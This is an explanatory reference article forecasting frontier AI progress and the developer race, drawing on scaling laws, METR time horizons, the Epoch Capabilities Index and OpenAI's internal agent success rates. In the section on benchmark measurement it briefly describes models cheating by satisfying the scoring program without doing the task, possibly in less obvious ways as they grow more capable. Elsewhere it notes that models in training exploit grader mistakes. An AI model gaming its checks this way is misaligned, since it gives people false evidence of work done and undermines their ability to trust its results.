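# Will frontier AI models keep improving quickly, and will the race to build them continue?

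## What is being forecast, and what would settle it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. They write and fix software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

People who expect much from frontier models tend to claim that the best models will keep improving quickly, that developers will keep racing one another, and that the benefits of superhuman systems justify the investment. The first two claims are forecasts that events will confirm or refute, while the third is a value judgement. Knowing how frontier models are built, and why people thought their progress was predictable, helps explain why these claims need separate treatment.

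### How developers make a frontier model

Developers begin building a model with pretraining. They collect an enormous body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet very good at following instructions or completing tasks.

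Reinforcement learning comes next, usually after a round of training on example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For a programming task, the checker may run the code. Since 2024, developers have used this method to train "reasoning" models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

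That working uses computing power each time somebody uses the model, and up to a point, more of it produces better answers without further training. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, lets customers choose among four levels of thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens costs two cents, and 50,000 tokens of working cost two dollars.

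### Who the frontier developers are

In December 2026 three American companies lead. OpenAI's top model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is the version with safeguards strong enough for general release. Google has the Gemini 4 family, with Carbon for the longest and hardest tasks.

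Just before those Anthropic and OpenAI releases, the leading models were within two points of each other on a composite of many tests. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* gives scores of 59 for Carbon, 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta's latest Muse model scored 50, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 46, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 34. The other Chinese developers to know are Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, DeepSeek, and Z.ai, which makes GLM.

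### Scaling laws

The idea that progress could be predicted came from a regularity in pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models on web text, the biggest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero, while a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%.

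When the researchers divided a compute budget in the best way they could find, loss fell as a power of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. A model's loss would fall from 3.00 to 2.67, and the probability it typically gives the right token would rise from 5% to 7%. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to 2.38. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Under this law, gains are steady but returns to compute diminish steeply. The law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extrapolate.

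Two years later, a team at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, corrected the advice on how to split a larger budget between a bigger model and more text. For a tenfold budget, the 2020 results implied a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Developers make smaller adjustments to a model as training proceeds, and the results differed partly because Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. This made short runs look worse than they needed to and extra data look less valuable.

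Hoffmann's team then tested the new recipe directly. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. Chinchilla got the same compute with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, by more than seven percentage points on a well-known exam-style test called MMLU. The team also fitted a fuller formula for the loss:

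L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow, leaving E, the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove.

Kaplan and colleagues had also expected their trend to flatten, and they estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where their equations contradicted each other. That is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's training run, at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, had already used two-thirds of that amount. The trend did not flatten at that point, partly because the contradiction arose from a training recipe that added data too slowly, and developers changed the recipe. This is a reason for caution about both extending a trend and predicting its end. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026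 text on the theory of deep learning, treats such power laws as local empirical models because different training regimes can have different slopes.

### Why lower loss is not the same as more capability

The weak step in forecasting is predicting a model's useful abilities, which are what buyers care about, from its loss. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that loss is an average that gives every token equal weight. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the word "is" counts as much as "Canberra", though only "Canberra" tests whether the model knows the capital. Two models with the same loss can therefore perform differently on the same task.

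Some abilities also appear abruptly. Small models fail a task at about the same rate whatever their size, and then a larger one succeeds. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says these "emergent" capabilities are hard to predict because the smaller models' results give forecasters no trend to extrapolate. On other tasks, performance gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then improves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance followed a clean linear trend with loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

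According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, models with equal loss reach equal capability if their pretraining data is the same, even when their size and architecture differ. This supports using loss as a guide to capability in controlled experiments. It is less useful for forecasting the industry, because rivals use different data and each developer changes its own from one generation to the next.

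The larger gap is that these laws describe only pretraining. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. A forecaster in 2022 who had the pretraining law exactly right would still have missed whatever reinforcement learning and giving models longer to work contributed to that difference. A forecast of fast progress therefore assumes that developers will find further methods, as well as that the pretraining laws will hold.

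### How the three claims depend on one another

People invest in AI because they expect it to bring benefits, and their money pays for the chips, electricity and researchers needed to build better models. Research matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. When one developer releases a better model, its rivals spend more to catch up. The new model also raises expectations of AI's benefits, which attracts more investment.

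Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes all of these links in one essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation, and he concludes that developers must slow down. Amodei runs one of the three leading companies, so he has both inside knowledge and a commercial stake. But his position is coherent, and it separates the claims about AI's benefits, its pace of progress and the race to build it.

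The race could also continue after progress slows. If each gain needs ten times the compute and new methods stop making up the difference, developers may spend more and more for smaller gains while still competing for customers. Or progress could stay fast after the race ends, if one company's models speed up its own research so much that nobody else stays close. Companies can also drop out by choice. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said publicly that they were comfortable with others leading. Both companies hold large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes this easier for them to say.

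Both forecasts could also come true while the claim about benefits is false. The chain depends on what investors expect to earn, and they can be wrong. Even if they are right, their returns don't account for harms to other people. A developer may keep going because it believes that stopping alone would only give someone else the lead, and that belief can drive a race that every participant would rather avoid. Conversely, superhuman systems might be well worth building and still arrive late because of electricity shortages or government intervention.

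No single measurement can settle the claim about benefits, because people who agree on every fact may still weigh an earlier cure against a risk of catastrophe differently. They may also have different alternatives in mind. Even if advanced AI is better than no AI, building it five years later might be better than building it now.

### A test for each forecast

The forecasts can have tests, though neither comes with one that everybody accepts. The two that follow are this reference's own yardsticks.

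The forecast on pace comes true only if the best ECI score rises by at least 14 points a year through 2028, the rate Epoch has measured since September 2024. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Two more years at the current rate would add 28 points, or 1.4 times the gap between those models. Globaia, a site that charts the index, cautions that Epoch refits the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points, so the starting and final scores should come from the same edition. The threshold is deliberately high. A rise of 10 points a year would miss it, though that is still faster than the 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

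The race counts as continuing if at least three developers stay within six months of the best model and keep raising their spending on training, and no binding limit is in force. A developer is within six months if its best model scores at least as high as the world's best model did six months earlier.

In a trial run on Epoch's table, the score to match on 2 August 2026 was 155.1, the top score six months earlier, held by GPT-5.2 Pro.

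| Developer | Best model by 2 August 2026 | ECI | 90% range | Within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 | No |
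| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 | No |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 | No |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | No |

Four developers met the condition, two of them Chinese, and Google missed it by half a point. Google's result fits Siegler's remark that August that the company had fallen behind again, though Gemini 4 made that remark out of date within three months. For six of the nine developers, the range of uncertainty includes the score to match, 155.1, so only Anthropic and OpenAI clearly passed. By 5 September that score would have risen to 158.6, and both Chinese companies would have needed a new model to keep their places. A verdict on the race should therefore rest on several dates and on whether at least three developers meet the condition each time, even if they are not the same three.

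Spending will be harder to check. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so outsiders will have to rely on estimates and company accounts. A binding limit means a law or an enforceable agreement that restricts what developers may train or how fast they may advance. Voluntary pauses do not count, because a company can end one whenever it likes. In August 2026, Siegler found no formal agreement to slow down, even as OpenAI was pausing some of its own work. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, but concedes that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult without government support. If governments made such limits enforceable, the race in this sense would be over, even if the companies still competed for customers.

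## How fast have frontier models improved?

Most forecasts of AI progress start from either Epoch's index, the ECI, or the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both measures have risen fast, and began to rise faster in 2024. They also share some weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

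### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon always comes with a success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR doesn't count the time the model takes, which may be five minutes or five hours.

METR starts by timing people on software tasks. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to training a classifier, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR typically collects about four attempts at each task from software engineers and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60, so the task counts as one hour.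 METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

METR then gives the model the same tasks, several times each, and records every success and failure. Models don't succeed at everything up to some length and fail at everything beyond it, so METR fits a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The fitted number α reflects the model's overall ability, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

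Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to ¼, a factor of 16, over four doublings of task length, so they halve with each doubling. The odds are 2 at 30 minutes and 1 (a 50% chance) at one hour, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results never lie exactly on a curve, so METR picks the values of α and β that best fit all of them. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so that many variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

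The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On a curve through those two points, each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. The 80% figure is more relevant to people who want to hand over work without checking it, though it still allows one failure in five.

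A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark alone. Different puzzles, or a comparison with faster people, would give different horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR fits the curves without using release dates and adds the dates only when it draws the chart. The exponential growth on that chart is therefore a finding rather than an assumption built into the method.

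### From four minutes to a working week

Most of the estimates below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is later than The Decoder's and comes from Lewis (2026), *General capability*, an essay on the limits of such measures. Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of METR's range in May 2026, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

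| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's result) | roughly 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the task-completion time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the series has gaps because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases.

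METR originally estimated, from models released between 2019 and 2024, that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, it released a larger task suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). When METR re-estimated 14 models with the new suite, the doubling time depended heavily on the starting date of the fit.

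| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Improvement sped up over the period, so later starting dates give faster growth. They also leave fewer models in the fit, so one unusually good or bad result matters more. Extrapolated over two years, the growth rate in the first row gives a 13-fold increase, while the rate in the last row gives almost 300-fold.

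*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning several times a year while it took a small share of computing budgets, but that once it takes a large share, this spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

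By November 2026 there was little sign of that slowdown. METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, now called TH2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and the task length for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models did far worse on tasks that call for judgement.

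The 3.6-month doubling time comes from press reports and may be imprecise, but the exact value matters little, since 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year and four months means eightfold. The reported working week is also about what the earlier trend would predict. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. The 12-hour and 40-hour figures come from different test suites, so this is only a rough check.

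### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't show a trend over many years. Weak models all score close to 0% on it and strong models close to 100%, so it separates models only while they are somewhere in between. Epoch AI built the ECI because models now pass through that middle stretch very quickly. The index joins many benchmarks together with one equation:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

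C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A middling model scores 88%, so its capability is 2 units higher. On the hard benchmark, the middling model scores 12% and a new model scores 50%, so the new model is another 2 units higher. The old and new models are therefore 4 units apart, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch's software does this for all models and benchmarks at once, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. It works with sparse data. Lewis counts about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and most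 of the models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

The best ECI score rises in nearly a straight line while METR's time horizons rise ever more steeply, mostly because the two measures use different units. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest models available could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That fits the reported working week, though Todd extrapolated from the index and did not test models on such tasks.

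### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch initially dated the acceleration to April 2024. In data through December 2025, the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after that month, compared with roughly 8 before it, an increase of about 90%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests more carefully for a bend in the trend, since one seen in a chart can be an accident. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a single straight line, a pair of lines and a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. To avoid favoring curves that merely bend to suit past data, they fitted each one to the early data only, checked its predictions for the following six months, then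 added the next observation and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it, rather than a single straight line. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch doesn't attribute these gains to reasoning alone, because developers also expanded reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power per answer in the same few months.

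Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. The choice between them matters a lot for the forecast, because the pair of lines describes a step up to a faster but steady pace, while the accelerating curves describe a pace that keeps increasing. The data to April 2026 were not enough to distinguish them. METR has since concluded that development inside Anthropic is running at very roughly twice its earlier speed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

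Only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, with a single straight line fitting its results best. Epoch suggests that this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers, and Epoch cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

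Lewis is more sceptical and argues that the acceleration comes partly from the tests. Benchmarks multiplied from 2024 onwards, and the new ones concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. On average they also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. An index that gives increasing weight to the strengths of new models will rise faster even if their broader ability grows at the same rate as before.

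METR's suite could produce a similar bend, because it joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed. With ten steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of tasks, and one that gets each right 95% of the time finishes 60%. Small gains in reliability therefore raise the success rate more on longer tasks, and METR's trend bends at about the point where models have solved the short ones. This would explain why WeirdML V2, which is a single benchmark throughout, shows no bend.

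Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. The argument also has an obvious weakness, because a model that finished 60% of long tasks instead of 35% would be more useful even if the gain came from steadier steps. The argument weakens comparisons that span 2024, such as the claim that progress has doubled in speed, more than estimates of the rate since then, such as the ECI's rise of 14 points a year.

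### Running out of hard tasks

METR's highest estimates are much less certain than those in the middle of its series. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Much of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could fall within that margin of error.

The cause is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. METR can estimate a model's horizon accurately only if the suite includes many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Cotra (2026) counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. So few clear failures put only a weak upper limit on the estimate of its horizon.

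METR needs more tasks to narrow the range. Running the model more often on the same tasks adds little information, because a model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%.

The fitted curve can also give odd results for the strongest models. Lewis describes an experiment in which somebody changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed. Its time horizon fell by about a quarter, even though better results should not lower it. The change had made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line earlier. This is a reason to distrust small differences between leading models' horizons, and to look at their success rates on long tasks as well.

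New tasks also stop being useful quickly. METR used its first suite for about ten months, from March 2025 until it introduced a replacement in January 2026. It last tested a new model on the replacement in May, about four months later. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR would have to build longer ones.

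Hard benchmarks are expensive to make. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, shocked many academics in 2024 by costing about a hundred thousand dollars. For METR's method, timing people is itself expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take four weeks of a skilled engineer's time, and doing the same for 31 such tasks would take about two and a half years. If models keep doubling their horizons every four months, the tasks needed to test them will become eight times longer each year. Testers could use fewer attempts or more expert guesses, but either would make the human times less reliable.

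When a benchmark saturates, with scores levelling off near 100%, AI progress can seem to have stalled when the test has only become too easy to measure further gains. People may also credit a model that passes every test with far more ability than the tests could have detected. The ECI is less affected by saturation than a single suite of benchmarks because Epoch can add harder benchmarks without starting again, provided that enough models have been tested on both the old and new ones.

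Testers must also decide how to count cheating, where a model satisfies the program that scores it without doing the task. The model in the earlier example succeeded on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If half of its four-hour successes were cheats and testers counted them as failures, its success rate on those tasks would drop to 10% and its horizon would fall from 60 minutes to about 44. Excluding those attempts would give a third result. None of these rules is clearly right, because a model that cheats might have managed the task honestly. To measure a trend, testers need to use the same rule every time and catch cheating equally well in old and new models. The second condition is harder to meet, since a more capable model may cheat in less obvious ways.

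### Are equal steps equally hard?

On METR's chart, 3 minutes is as far from 30 minutes as 30 minutes is from five hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian show that the first step is much easier for models. They re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating how a task's difficulty for models rises with the time it takes people, without assuming the shape of that relationship in advance. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one.

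To test whether this was a real improvement, they set aside a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted their curves to the rest and predicted the results on the tasks they had set aside. Their curves predicted better than METR's type of curve on all 12 scores they used. The advantage came mainly from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

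Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those estimates were almost identical to the values METR had plotted, so it doesn't quite follow that METR's chart exaggerates the progress of 2023 and 2024. Because METR assumed a straight line, its chart was a good picture of ability but a poorer guide to task length in the 2-to-30-minute range. The exponential trend survives, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't dispute it. Their finding matters more for longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily as tasks grow from a day to a month. If difficulty barely rises over part of that range, horizons could jump with little improvement in the models, and if it rises steeply, healthy progress could look like a stall.

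Lewis takes the objection much further and argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units. Degrees of temperature are equal units, since one more degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A claim that progress is accelerating needs equal units because it compares the size of one step with the size of another. Benchmarks reliably provide only a ranking. If one pupil scores six out of ten in a maths test and another scores four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better.

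A rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit on the ECI because its equation uses a logistic curve, but other curves can fit the scores about as well. Lewis concedes that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A more serious problem is that even a scale that perfectly measured the ability to answer benchmark questions might not measure the abilities people care about in equal units.

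Time does have equal units, but Lewis argues that capability isn't proportional to a model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain of 426 minutes between these two versions would be bigger than all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child who doesn't know the times tables can work out an answer in a minute, but might need weeks with textbooks to do one question from a doctoral exam. If so, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon.

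This objection is persuasive against the slogan that AI is "improving exponentially" if it means that AI becomes many times more intelligent each year. It matters much less for forecasts about tasks. Researchers can test whether a model succeeds half the time at a week's worth of programming, and can date when one first did. An employer deciding whether to hand over that work doesn't need to know if the model is twice as intelligent as last year's. Researchers can also check a forecast that the best ECI score will rise by 14 points a year, even if nobody ever establishes what a point represents.

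## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

A typical benchmark task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Lee points out that real tasks, by contrast, often depend on other tasks and other people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the job went well. Until September 2026 there was little detailed evidence of how much these differences matter. Since then OpenAI and Google have published success rates for the work their own staff give to AI agents. Agents manage much shorter tasks in this work than on benchmarks, but OpenAI's figures show them improving at broadly the same rate as on benchmarks by at least one measure.

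### Why checkable tasks improve first

Reinforcement learning needs a great many scored attempts, and software can score attempts at a programming problem for almost nothing. Newsroom America contrasts programming with choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A developer could score millions of attempts at programming problems in the year it may take to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Developers can have people or other models grade open-ended work, but people are slow and expensive, and a model in training learns to exploit any grader's mistakes.

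Developers find it easiest to train models on tasks whose answers can be checked. Benchmark makers prefer these tasks too, because they need scoring to be cheap and consistent. As a result, benchmark scores can rise faster than ability at other work, even if nobody cheats or trains on the test itself.

Some skill surely transfers. A model that has learned to find faults in a program has probably learned something about finding faults in an argument. But a benchmark made up entirely of checkable tasks can't measure how much transfers.

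### How METR's tasks differ from a job

METR acknowledged in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, and that the link between time horizons and real-world impact was unclear.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a much harsher case, based partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The tasks were scored automatically and involved no other agents to work with or compete against. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and few penalized single mistakes. The environment usually changed only when the model changed it. METR also rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors of this kind, and no model it had then tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been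 the headline result. Those models are long out of date, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to current ability, but the difference between tidy and messy tasks is still relevant.

Witkin also distrusts METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR recruited many of the engineers through its staff's professional contacts, paid them by the hour, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. More importantly, the recruits were new to the projects. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits, so a task that METR counts as five hours might take a specialist half an hour.

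METR's defenders reply that if all the times are too long by the same factor, the rate of growth is still right. Witkin answers that the factor probably varies. For example, a model's measured horizon might rise from one hour to ten, which is 3.3 doublings. If specialists are 5 times faster on the one-hour tasks and 18 times faster on the ten-hour tasks, the horizon in specialist time would rise only from 12 minutes to 33. That is 1.5 doublings, so progress would be less than half as fast as measured.

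This is possible, but nobody has shown that the factor grows with length. Some of Witkin's own evidence suggests the opposite. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's engineers spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead inflates the times for short tasks in particular, so removing it would make the growth in horizons steeper. A series that doesn't use METR's timings would be a better test of the growth rate.

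### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI published such a series in November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents succeeded at research tasks inside the company:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A success means the agent completed the task without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI describes both the success rates and the human times as estimates. The time bands therefore rest on weaker evidence than METR's task times, most of which come from timing people as they completed the tasks.

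Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives two more of OpenAI's figures, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. In broader categories, TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

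In these figures, agents don't always do well when software can check the result. Engineers can run inference code and measure its speed, yet inference work has the lowest rate. Large codebases, scarce computing power and mistakes with serious consequences may matter as much as ease of checking, and METR said its tasks lacked similar conditions. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter.

Because the success rates differ so much, a change in the mix of tasks can move the average even when the agents stay the same. If agents get equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, their overall success rate is 52%. It drops to 38.5% if three-quarters of the tasks are inference code, and rises to 65.5% if three-quarters are monitoring.

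OpenAI itself warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. This could bias the trend in either direction. It would overstate the improvement if researchers learned what agents do well and delegated more of it, and understate it if they grew more ambitious and delegated harder work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) provides some evidence of growing ambition, reporting that researchers were assigning more complex and longer-running tasks. Splitting the results by task length removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

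The mix probably doesn't explain everything. If those were the only two kinds of work, monitoring would have to grow from almost none of the work to half of it for the mix alone to double the success rate from 26% to 52%. OpenAI could check this by recalculating each month's average with the October mix.

A deeper limitation is that the series covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. In the data OpenAI published in September, agents still rarely did high-level planning. The 46% success rate on delegated tasks therefore doesn't measure how often agents would succeed at research as a whole.

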